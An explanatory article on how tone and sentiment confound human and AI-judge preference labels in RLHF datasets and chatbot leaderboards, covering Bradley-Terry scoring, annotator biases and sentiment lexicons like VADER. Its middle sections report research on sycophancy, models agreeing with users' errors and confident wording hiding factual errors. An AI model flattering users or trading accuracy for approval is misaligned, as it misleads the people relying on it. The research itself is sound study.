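# Sentiment and tone as confounds in preference labels

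## What a preference label records and how tone gets into it

Developers train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely using comparisons between replies. A person, or sometimes another language model acting as an AI judge, reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. The prompt and its two replies are called a comparison pair, and the record of the choice is called a preference label.

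A preference label is meant to record a judgement of how helpful, correct or safe a reply is. That judgement is the label's evaluative content. But anyone judging a reply also reads its wording, which may be friendly, flat or rude. A warm reply may win because it is better or because it is warm, and the label is the same in both cases. Statisticians call something a confound when it varies along with the quality of interest and also affects the label, so that the two are hard to tell apart. Both tone and sentiment could be confounds, where sentiment means how positive or negative a text's wording is when scored by a stated instrument.

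### From a click to a score

Preference labels are mainly used to train chatbots and to rank them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, collected choices from paid crowdworkers and fitted a reward model to them, which reads a reply and returns a score. They then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the chatbot learned to write replies that score well. The website Chatbot Arena uses its visitors' votes to rank chatbots in a public league table.

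Both uses rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Every competitor has a score *s*, and the probability that A wins against B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. On a leaderboard the competitors are chatbots, with one score each. In a reward model they are replies, and a neural network computes each score from the prompt and the reply. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to both replies' scores doesn't change the probability of either being chosen,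 so the labels can determine the gap between the scores of two replies to a prompt but not their absolute level.

In the formula, *s* can reflect things other than quality. Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers, but one is friendlier and voters pick it 60% of the time. Their fitted scores will then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is about 70 points on the chess-style Elo scale that Bai and colleagues also use. An analyst can add a separate term for tone, but the basic model has none, so its scores include the whole effect of friendliness.

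### Where the labels come from

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (helpful and harmless, reinforcement learning from human feedback), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one part of the data, they were told to choose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other part, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the label marks the worse of the two. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" mean and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with dead links. On a sample of about 320 pairs, workers and researchers agreed roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The public dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026).

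*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than human labellers. The dataset contains 255,864 replies to 63,967 instructions, four per instruction, from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the replies to each instruction yields about 340,000 comparison pairs.

MT-Bench is much smaller. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, ran six models on them and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, pairs of these voters agreed 81% of the time.

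On Chatbot Arena, any member of the public can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). That paper reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a total of over 3 million. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, stops people from voting on reputation, but voters still see the tone of each answer.

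UltraFeedback's four scores give some idea of why one reply beat another, but none of them measures tone. The human labels mostly record an outcome without a reason. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own votes combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure.

### A pair about drinking

Oprea and Bâra reproduce a pair of replies from HH-RLHF that helps distinguish the notions. A user asks how much alcohol is all right per day, and the assistant wrongly recommends a few drinks as a regular part of the diet. The user then writes that getting drunk feels much better. In the rejected reply, the assistant begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and asks how the user feels without drink. In the chosen reply, it says that alcohol sounds like the user's way of calming down under stress and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead.

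Tone is the manner in which a reply addresses the user. The rejected reply is cheerful, the chosen one is calm and a little concerned, and neither is unfriendly. Topic valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the subject matter is, whatever the manner. Both replies are about heavy drinking, but the chosen one also brings up stress in order to help. An instrument that counts positive and negative words would find "glad" and "enjoying" in the rejected reply and "stressed" twice in the chosen one. It would probably rate the chosen reply as less positive, which would make this a discordant pair. That score would reflect the reply's topic at least as much as its tone. The replies also differ in evaluative content, which is distinct from both tone and topic valence. The rejected reply approves of a dangerous habit, while the chosen one offers a way out of it.

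The annotator most likely reacted to the approval in the chosen reply. But that reply is also longer (50 words against 20), and it gives advice, while the other asks a question that a counsellor might well ask. We can't tell from a single label which of these differences mattered.

The word "glad" creates a further problem because it both sets the reply's tone and expresses approval of heavy drinking. Removing the gladness would also remove most of that approval, so nobody could change the tone in this pair without changing the evaluative content.

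### Four routes between tone and label

Tone and label can become linked in at least four ways. With arrows for causes:

- **Reaction:** tone → how much the annotator likes the reply → label
- **Shared origin:** stronger model → better content → label, and also stronger model → warmer tone
- **Topic:** prompt → tone of the replies, and also prompt → what the annotator rewards → label
- **Need:** the user's situation and the tone of the reply → quality of the reply → label

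When people worry about tone, most think of reaction, where an annotator picks the friendlier of two replies with the same content. This is plausible when annotators have no firm view of the content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "constructed" preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever features are salient, and friendliness in a chat reply is more salient than a subtle error. If the label is meant to carry evaluative content, this influence contaminates it. The contamination would still be manageable if good and bad replies were equally likely to be warmly worded, because an analyst with enough pairs could then estimate the effects of tone and content separately.

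There is usually no reason to expect such an even spread. The training that makes a model accurate may also make it polite, in which case warm replies win more often even if no annotator cares about warmth. Tone then predicts the label without influencing it. A rule that guesses winners from sentiment alone could beat chance on such data, but that would not prove that any annotator preferred cheerfulness. Tone is a confound in the full sense when it both shares a cause with quality and influences the label. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes the same structure for reply length, which may go with content because the two have a common cause, or because annotators lean towards longer text.

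Cui and colleagues tried to break the link between style and quality when they collected the UltraFeedback replies. They included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one family's style appears in both good and poor replies. This should help with differences in style between families, but it can't help much if the larger models within a family are also warmer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such a link harms a reward model. They took UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following and defined the "true" reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then built training sets that varied in how strongly the two scores were correlated, and tested the resulting reward models on new pairs in which the scores had either the same correlation as in training or a negative one.

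| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who checked the reward model only on pairs like the training pairs would see almost nothing wrong, even though accuracy on the other kind of pair fell by nearly seven points. Some gap exists even at zero correlation, so not all of it comes from training. Both features were legitimate parts of quality in this experiment, so applying the result to tone is an analogy. It seems a fair one, because pairs in which two features nearly always agree contain little information about which of them matters.

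Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so if a grim subject lowered every reply's score by the same amount, that amount would cancel in the Bradley-Terry difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that features of the prompt matter when they interact with features of the reply. Topic and tone can interact in this way. Cheerfulness helps in a birthday toast, but when someone asks for help with a burglary, the right reply is a refusal, and the cheerful reply is probably the one that goes along with the plan. In a dataset that pools both kinds of prompt, the average link between sentiment and label depends on how many of each it contains. Topic is the confounder here, and it distorts the apparent effect of tone. The natural remedy is to estimate tone's effect separately for each kind of prompt.

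That remedy is limited by which replies appear in the data. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, work-related prompts draw formal replies. If informal replies to such prompts almost never occur, the data contain almost nothing about how annotators would have judged them. Differences between the people writing the prompts can also confound the labels. Where voters write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, people who bring personal troubles may draw gentler replies and also value gentleness more than people who bring code. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated such a case on HH-RLHF, with labellers who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each labeller's objective always matched the type of prompt, all three of their reward models fell to just under 55% accuracy on mismatched cases.

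Tone is sometimes part of what a user needs. Suppose a user writes that her mother died on Sunday and asks how to cancel her mother's phone contract. Two replies list the same steps, but one opens with a short line of sympathy and stays sober, while the other is full of exclamation marks. An annotator who prefers the sober reply has judged correctly, because the user needed that tone as well as the steps. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared replies to coding prompts on behalf of a described user and rated "Tone/Style Fit" as one of seven dimensions, under instructions to leave correctness aside. The study was small and didn't involve situations like grief, but it treated tone as something that can fit one user and not another.

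Tone can also be a mediator, a feature through which quality affects the label. Suppose a model writes gently because it has correctly interpreted the user's situation, and the annotator picks the reply because it is gentle. An analyst who subtracts the effect of tone will also subtract some of the effect of that correct interpretation. The same loss occurs when tone is part of the quality itself, as with the phone contract. The drinking pair probably belongs here, at least in part, since a model that identified a drinking problem would be unlikely to write a reply that sounded pleased about it.

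The right way to handle tone depends on how it influenced the preference label, and tone can influence a single comparison in several ways at once. Adjusting for tone makes sense when annotators merely like warm wording, but it does damage when the user needed the warmth.

### When sentiment is the target

None of this arises in one well-known kind of experiment. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, needed labels with a known right answer to test a method for choosing which pairs to label. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, on IMDb film reviews and used a ready-made sentiment classifier to decide every comparison. The preferred text was the one the classifier rated more likely to be positive. The same classifier then graded the trained model's texts.

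In the IMDb task, sentiment alone determines the label, so a reward model that learned only to detect positivity would have learned exactly the right thing. Good results on this task therefore show that reward models can learn sentiment from comparisons, but they are no evidence of how much sentiment affects the labels people give for helpfulness.

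## Why annotators favour friendly or harsh wording

An annotator may pick the friendlier reply because it is pleasant to read, or the sterner one because its writer seems to know more. Psychologists had found both tendencies decades before anyone trained a chatbot on preference labels.

### Three psychology experiments

For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson videotaped two interviews with a college lecturer who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warm in one and cold in the other. At the University of Michigan, 118 students each watched one tape and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Those who saw the warm tape tended to find all three appealing, while those who saw the cold tape tended to find them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the tapes, but his face and accent didn't. The students denied that liking or disliking him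 had affected their ratings, and some who saw the cold tape believed that his looks and accent had made them dislike him.

Psychologists call the spread of a general impression to judgments of separate qualities the halo effect. In a comparison pair, it would lead an annotator to give a friendly reply extra credit for accuracy while sincerely believing that she judged accuracy alone. In *The Halo Effect Revisited*, Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) found the effect again, even among students they had warned about it.

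Attribute framing is a narrower effect, in which people judge the same fact differently depending on whether the wording is positive or negative. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Frame of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product*, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The "lean" group rated it more favourably, but the gap shrank when people tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which people average their impressions from the label and the taste, so informative experience dilutes the effect of the wording. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) reviewed later work in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* and found attribute framing to be one of the more consistent framing effects. Annotators can get similar direct evidence by running the code or looking up the claim.

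Harsh wording can make a writer seem more competent. Teresa Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, had people read positive and negative book reviews and rate the reviewers. They considered the negative reviewers less likeable but more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. An annotator looking for expertise might therefore choose a harsher reply than an annotator looking for a pleasant assistant would.

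Amabile's finding seems to generalise less well than the other two. In *How Opinions Are Received by Online Communities*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009) tested the idea using readers' "helpful" votes on about four million Amazon book reviews. On the US site, reviews that rated a book slightly below its average were voted less helpful than reviews slightly above it, the reverse of what Amabile's result would predict. A low star rating is only a rough stand-in for harsh wording, but helpfulness votes are much closer to preference labels than ratings of a reviewer's intelligence are.

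### Friendliness and truthfulness in HH-RLHF

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined what people had favoured in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They were mainly interested in sycophancy, where a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of the dataset on 23 features, including friendliness, empathy, politeness, optimism and truthfulness. For each feature, GPT-4 could also judge the two replies about equal.

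They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from those answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature when all the others are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the difference between the two scores is now a sum with one term per feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reaches about 72%, so 23 crude features predict choices almost as accurately as the large model.

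No feature, including friendliness, empathy and truthfulness, moved a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Annotators did favour truthfulness. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and an authoritative manner was even stronger in some variants of the analysis.

Tone features tend to occur together, so their combined effect can be larger than six points. Suppose, using invented values, that friendliness, empathy, politeness and optimism each independently added 3 points to a reply's win rate. A reply that was stronger on all four and equal on everything else would then win about 62% of the time. The regression estimates the effect of friendliness with all else equal, but few replies are friendlier without also being more polite or empathetic.

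Sharma and colleagues had particular trouble separating the effect of agreeing with beliefs the user stated from the effect of agreeing with beliefs the user only implied. The two estimates had a correlation of −0.3, meaning that the fit could trade one off against the other. The researchers therefore reported a combined effect and cautioned that the separate values may be unreliable. Correlations between the other estimates were generally weaker. The researchers also refitted the model with a sixth of the data left out, and again with individual features removed. The effect sizes changed somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

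These checks can't rule out a halo effect in GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 tends to label the friendlier reply as more truthful, the regression will attribute some of friendliness's effect to truthfulness. The researchers inspected the labels by hand and got similar results with Anthropic's Claude 2, but two language models could easily share the same bias. The six-point ceiling is probably also a little low, because the statistical method starts by assuming that every effect is close to zero. This shrinks the estimates, especially for features on which the replies seldom differ.

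### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested more directly whether the way a text is written affects what annotators notice. They first collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group checked it for ten kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

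As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a reply that the model had written for a different prompt. Such a reply deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch does not affect whether its facts are true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched replies. The researchers suspect that people form an opinion of a reply at first sight and then find errors to match, a negative form of the halo effect.

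In a second experiment, the three researchers gave the models hidden instructions about manner. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked the replies for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of replies, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

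| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious replies contained the most errors and the authoritative ones the fewest, but the researchers concluded the opposite. The crowdworkers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative replies and more than half their rate in cautious ones. The researchers found that cautious replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain the researchers' low figure for cautious replies, but it makes the crowdworkers' high one harder to justify.

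The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, but it would take a lot of bias to produce a reversal this large. A more serious limitation here is that assertiveness isn't the same as friendliness, though the two overlap. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the authoritative instruction led Meta's Llama 2 to call the drink "classic, delicious, and versatile" and to write that it was delighted to help. Hosking and colleagues also used a sentiment classifier as a rough measure of assertiveness, and its scores shifted with the instructions. The experiment therefore changed sentiment along with confidence, so its results don't show how much a friendly tone alone would have hidden.

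Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across all the replies. This is much weaker evidence than the error rates, because an assertive tone may be justified in good replies.

### Why hurried or non-expert annotators lean on tone

There is a simple reason to expect tone to matter more when an annotator can't check the content. Suppose she treats tone as a weak clue to quality, as people do when they trust a confident doctor. She combines it with her reading of the content and with her prior belief that the replies are about equally good. If the errors in these sources are independent and normally distributed, her best estimate of the quality gap gives tone the weight

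weight on tone = p_tone / (p_prior + p_content + p_tone)

where each *p* is a precision, or one divided by the variance of the error. Take a precision of 1 for the prior and 0.25 for tone. A careful expert might read the content with a precision of 4, in which case tone gets a weight of about 5% and content 76%. If haste or ignorance cuts the precision of her reading to 0.25, tone and content each get 17%. Her attitude to tone hasn't changed at all. She has less of everything else to go on, much like Levin and Gaeth's consumers before they tasted the beef.

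In this model, the annotator is behaving sensibly. If tone correlates with quality in the replies she sees, using it makes her labels more accurate on average. But her mistakes will all be in the same direction, so collecting more labels from annotators like her won't average them out.

The working conditions in Hosking and colleagues' study suggest that annotators do little checking. Crowdworkers received £0.30 for scoring a pair of replies and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker scored a pair in less than a minute and a half. Checking a pair for seven kinds of error took under three minutes, although the instructions asked workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on an agreement measure with a maximum of 1), which fits the idea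 that factual errors take more effort to spot than refusals.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing expertise. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that climate change is a hoax or that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the error and explained it, and a reply that agreed with the error as convincingly as possible. Five people judged each pair. They generally chose the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The study defined these as the ones Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true, which may not match what people find hard. The false replies had also been selected from thousands of attempts for their persuasiveness. The result shows that people without the relevant knowledge are easier to persuade, which may have nothing to do with warmth.

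Annotators' scores also depend on what they pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some annotators checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely in almost every category. This supports the idea that errors count for more when annotators have just looked for them, but the study didn't measure whether tone counted for less.

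Knowledge doesn't seem to remove the influence of style entirely. Kabir and colleagues (2023) found that people comparing answers to programming questions preferred ChatGPT's to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They attribute this partly to ChatGPT's chatty style. A proper test would randomly assign some annotators to hurry and others to take their time while varying only the tone of the replies, and none of these studies did that.

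### Preferences that change from one dataset to another

The evidence so far mostly concerns paid crowdworkers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven datasets without choosing features in advance. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of replies. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represented each difference using about four of 32 learned features, and a language model described those features in words. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding the replies' lengths constant.

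| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory language | +9 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
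| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |

Reddit users liked jokes, whereas annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, marked down both jokes and informality. These results show no general taste for cheerful or informal wording that a developer could measure once and subtract from every dataset.

Some of the variation comes from the replies annotators chose between. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but PRISM drew its replies from 21 models, so they differ in tone and in whether they answer at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies reflecting different values. These differ mainly in content, so the labels can reveal less about tone.

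Movva and colleagues do not claim that these features cause people's choices. They left out maths and coding prompts because correctness may decide those comparisons and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Embeddings could also miss differences in correctness on the remaining prompts. If optimistic replies in Community Alignment also tended to give sounder advice, some of the 12 points would be due to the advice rather than the optimism.

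Annotators' own explanations provide a partial check on the method. For 5,000 Community Alignment pairs, a language model judged whether the annotator's stated reason matched any feature active in that pair. It found a match 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features, so the method evidently picks up reasons that people recognise. But people can be sincere and still wrong about their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were.

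### Harsh replies on Reddit

The clearest case of harsh wording going with preference also comes from Reddit. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) of human-written Reddit replies. A language model proposed features of the preferred replies, and an automatic procedure kept the 50 that best helped another model reconstruct the texts. GPT-4 then rated replies from 1 to 10 on each feature, and the researchers fitted a linear model to predict which reply people preferred.

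In the fitted model, "uses a definitive negative tone" has a coefficient of 0.122. The feature is rated on a scale from neutral or positive to "extremely negative and harsh", so the positive coefficient means that a harsher reply has a better predicted chance of winning when its other ratings stay the same. A playful and whimsical tone also has a positive coefficient, 0.159. The model therefore favours both tones over a serious, neutral one, and a sarcastic comment can score high on both scales.

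In HH-RLHF, the same method gave a coefficient of 0.187 to "conveys a polite acknowledgment". Each dataset had its own list of features, and neither of these two features appears on the other dataset's list, so the coefficients don't establish that Reddit users prefer rudeness and crowdworkers prefer politeness.

Several things could explain the Reddit coefficient. Voters there are mostly spectators, and a harsh answer can be more entertaining when it is addressed to someone else. Voters could also be mistaking severity for expertise, as in Amabile's effect. Or the harsh replies may be right. If someone asks whether to wire money to a stranger who has promised them a job, the best answer is a flat no, which GPT-4 might well rate as definitively negative. The feature also combines negativity with certainty, and Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour definitive answers in general.

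The coefficient may not be very stable. Bravansky and colleagues tested how well models trained on separate halves of the data agreed. For Reddit, the most consistent model used only five features, and the researchers suspect that larger ones fitted noise and spurious correlations. The value of 0.122 comes from the model with all 50 features. Two similar features, a dismissive tone and a pessimistic one, are not among the ten with the largest coefficients, which is another reason not to read a general taste for negativity into this result. The finding still makes it plausible that annotators sometimes favour harsh wording, as Chatbot Arena users do when they ask for an insult and reward the chatbot that delivers it.

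### Refusals

Safety data contain negative wording for a different reason. A good reply to a would-be burglar might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that, because burglary is illegal and someone could get hurt." This is courteous, but the words "sorry", "illegal" and "hurt" would probably give it a lower sentiment score than a cheerful list of burglary tools. An annotator who picks the refusal is judging its content and may not like its wording.

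In the table above, HH-RLHF annotators marked down replies that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters marked down refusals more heavily than any other feature. If refusals contain more negative words than compliant replies, replies with negative wording will tend to win on HH-RLHF's dangerous prompts and lose on LMArena. The two groups could therefore feel the same way about tone and still produce opposite correlations between negative wording and preference.

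Refusals can also be warm. Without any added instruction, Llama 2 answered a question about sloe gin with "Hello! I'd be happy to help you", then warned that making it at home may not be legal everywhere and advised against trying. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, telling a model to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so an instruction about manner can change whether the user gets an answer. Any comparison of cautious and confident replies has to account for this, so the researchers left refusals out of their main results.

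One of the HH-RLHF features that Bravansky and colleagues extracted partly separates evaluative content from tone. Its scale runs from an indirect or polite refusal to a "very blunt or harsh" one. Whether a reply refuses is part of its evaluative content and how bluntly it refuses is tone, but a single sentiment score mixes the two.

### When warmth deserves to win

A preference for warmth isn't always a defect. The best argument for it is that a kind manner can do people good even when nothing else about the help changes. *Components of Placebo Effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of this idea with 262 people who had irritable bowel syndrome. One group stayed on a waiting list, a second received sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner, and a third received the same sham acupuncture from a warm, confident practitioner who talked with them at length. After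 three weeks, 28% of the waiting-list group reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of the second group and 62% of the third. The warm practitioners also spent more time with their patients, so warmth wasn't the only difference between the two acupuncture groups.

Tone could also affect how helpful a chat reply is. A beginner who receives harsh comments on her first program may stop reading before she reaches the correction, and a person in distress may not take advice from someone who sounds bored. In such cases, the reply that the user will read and act on is more helpful. Users may also reasonably want a pleasant assistant for its own sake. For overall scores, Hosking and colleagues asked annotators how happy they would personally be to receive each reply. An annotator who rewarded friendliness was following those instructions, so a developer who wants annotators to disregard it has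 to tell them.

Distinguishing this kind of preference from bias requires a question whose answer doesn't depend on tone. A factual claim is equally true or false however kindly it is stated, so Hosking and colleagues could identify a bias by comparing error rates. Someone may reasonably enjoy confident prose, but that is no reason to report fewer errors in it. Hosking and colleagues' test with misplaced replies and Levin and Gaeth's beef experiment work for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues' questions about misconceptions also have right answers, although a person who chose the false reply might have been persuaded by its arguments rather than its tone.

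The regressions on HH-RLHF, Reddit and the other datasets can't distinguish between annotators correctly judging that users needed a friendly reply and friendliness distracting them from a mistake. Either could produce a positive weight on friendliness. The evidence of bias is also more about assertiveness than warmth, and the two may have different effects. Readers in Amabile's study thought the kinder reviewers were less expert, so a gentle tone might make some annotators check the facts more closely.

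## Scoring sentiment and predicting labels from it alone

A sentiment-only baseline guesses the preferred reply in each comparison pair by picking the one with the more positive wording, without using the prompt or checking any facts. If the guesses are right clearly more than half the time, sentiment and preference are correlated in that dataset, whatever the reason. Researchers in natural language inference run similar tests, called partial-input baselines, where a model has to answer a question after seeing only part of it. A sentiment-only baseline takes very little effort to run, but its result depends on how the researcher converts wording into a sentiment score.

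### Word lists, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest tools for scoring sentiment are lists that give each word a value. AFINN, by Finn Årup Nielsen, uses whole numbers from −5 to +5. For example, "breathtaking" is 5 and "brutal" is −3. A text's score is the sum of its words' values.

For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) used finer values, having ten people rate each of about 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to +4. They kept just over 7,500 of them. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER then adjusts these values for context. Exclamation marks, capital letters and adverbs such as "extremely" strengthen the sentiment. A negator such as "not" among the three preceding words reverses the sign of a word's value. The word "but" halves the weight of what comes before it and increases the weight of what comes after by half.

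On tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.881 with the average rating of 20 people, about the same as a single human rater's (0.888). But a chatbot's reply can be many times longer than a tweet. Hutto and Gilbert themselves complain that researchers often use word lists with little regard for whether they suit the texts.

A trained sentiment classifier learns from labeled texts, often reviews. The IMDb classifier that Das and colleagues used, for example, estimates how likely a film review is to be positive. When such a classifier is applied to a chatbot's reply, it measures how closely the reply resembles a positive film review. Because the score is a probability, a text that is only mildly cheerful can score 0.99 if the classifier is almost certain that it is positive.

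Hutto and Gilbert trained several classifiers on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials. On three of the four kinds of text, VADER did at least as well as the classifiers trained on that kind. Those classifiers used 2014 methods, and modern ones handle grammar much better. Modern classifiers can still learn the wrong thing for this purpose if they are trained only on reviews.

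A language model can instead rate a reply against a written rubric, for instance from 1 for "hostile" to 5 for "very warm", while being told to ignore the subject matter. Chatbot Arena's operators used a tone rubric like this to adjust their leaderboard. The big advantage over counting pleasant words is that the researcher can ask about tone directly. But the model may rate a reply as friendlier because it is correct, a halo effect like the one that could have affected GPT-4's labels in Sharma and colleagues' study. GPT-4 also supplied UltraFeedback's preference labels, so if it rated the tone as well, any quirk that influenced both sets of ratings would look like a link between tone and preference.

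### VADER's arithmetic for the drinking pair

VADER adds up the adjusted values of a text's words and squeezes the sum *S* into the range from −1 to 1. In NLTK, a Python library for language processing that includes a copy of VADER, the formula is

score = S / √(S² + 15)

In the drinking pair from HH-RLHF, the annotator rejected the reply that began "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and chose a calmer one that suggested deep breaths. VADER's published lexicon has values for only a few of the words in these replies, and none of VADER's context rules changes those values.

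| Reply | Words with a value | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | glad 2.0, enjoying 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.751 |
| Chosen | like 1.5, helpful 1.8, calm 1.3 (twice), stressed −1.4 (twice) | 3.1 | 0.625 |

The sentiment gap (chosen minus rejected) is −0.126, so the pair is discordant. That seems right, since the rejected reply sounds more cheerful, but VADER arrives at this result rather haphazardly.

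The word "like" comes from "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", where it doesn't express liking. The people who rated the lexicon saw each word without context and probably had the verb in mind. Without "like", the chosen reply's sum is 1.6, its score is 0.382, and the gap is −0.369. Misreading this one word therefore removes about two thirds of the gap. The lexicon file lists the standard deviation of each word's ratings, but the algorithm uses only the average, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*.

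Most of the other words describe the situation. "Stressed" refers to the user's state, and "calm" refers first to what the user gets from alcohol and then to what the breathing exercises should do. "Glad" is probably the only word in the table that clearly reflects the assistant's tone.

### Topic words, negation and long replies

Topic words can lower a reply's sentiment score because the reply is thorough. AFINN gives "burglary" a value of −2 and "cancel" a value of −1. For the user whose mother had died and who wanted to cancel a phone contract, a reply that uses "cancel" five times while explaining the steps loses five points, however kind its wording. A vague reply that leaves out the steps doesn't lose those points.

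Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016) conclude in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* that neither reversing the sign of a word's sentiment score nor shifting the score by a fixed amount reproduces people's judgments of negated phrases. They used people's judgments to score 3,207 words and short phrases from −1 to 1. Adding a negator lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. The effect also depended on the negator. "Will not be" changed the score by 0.41 more than "never" did.

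VADER multiplies a negated word's value by −0.74, so "not horrible" scores 1.85, almost as much as "good" at 1.9, although most people would read it as fainter praise. VADER also misses a negator that comes more than three words before the word it applies to. It would score an assistant's polite correction, such as "I don't think this plan is good", as praise because "good" keeps its full value.

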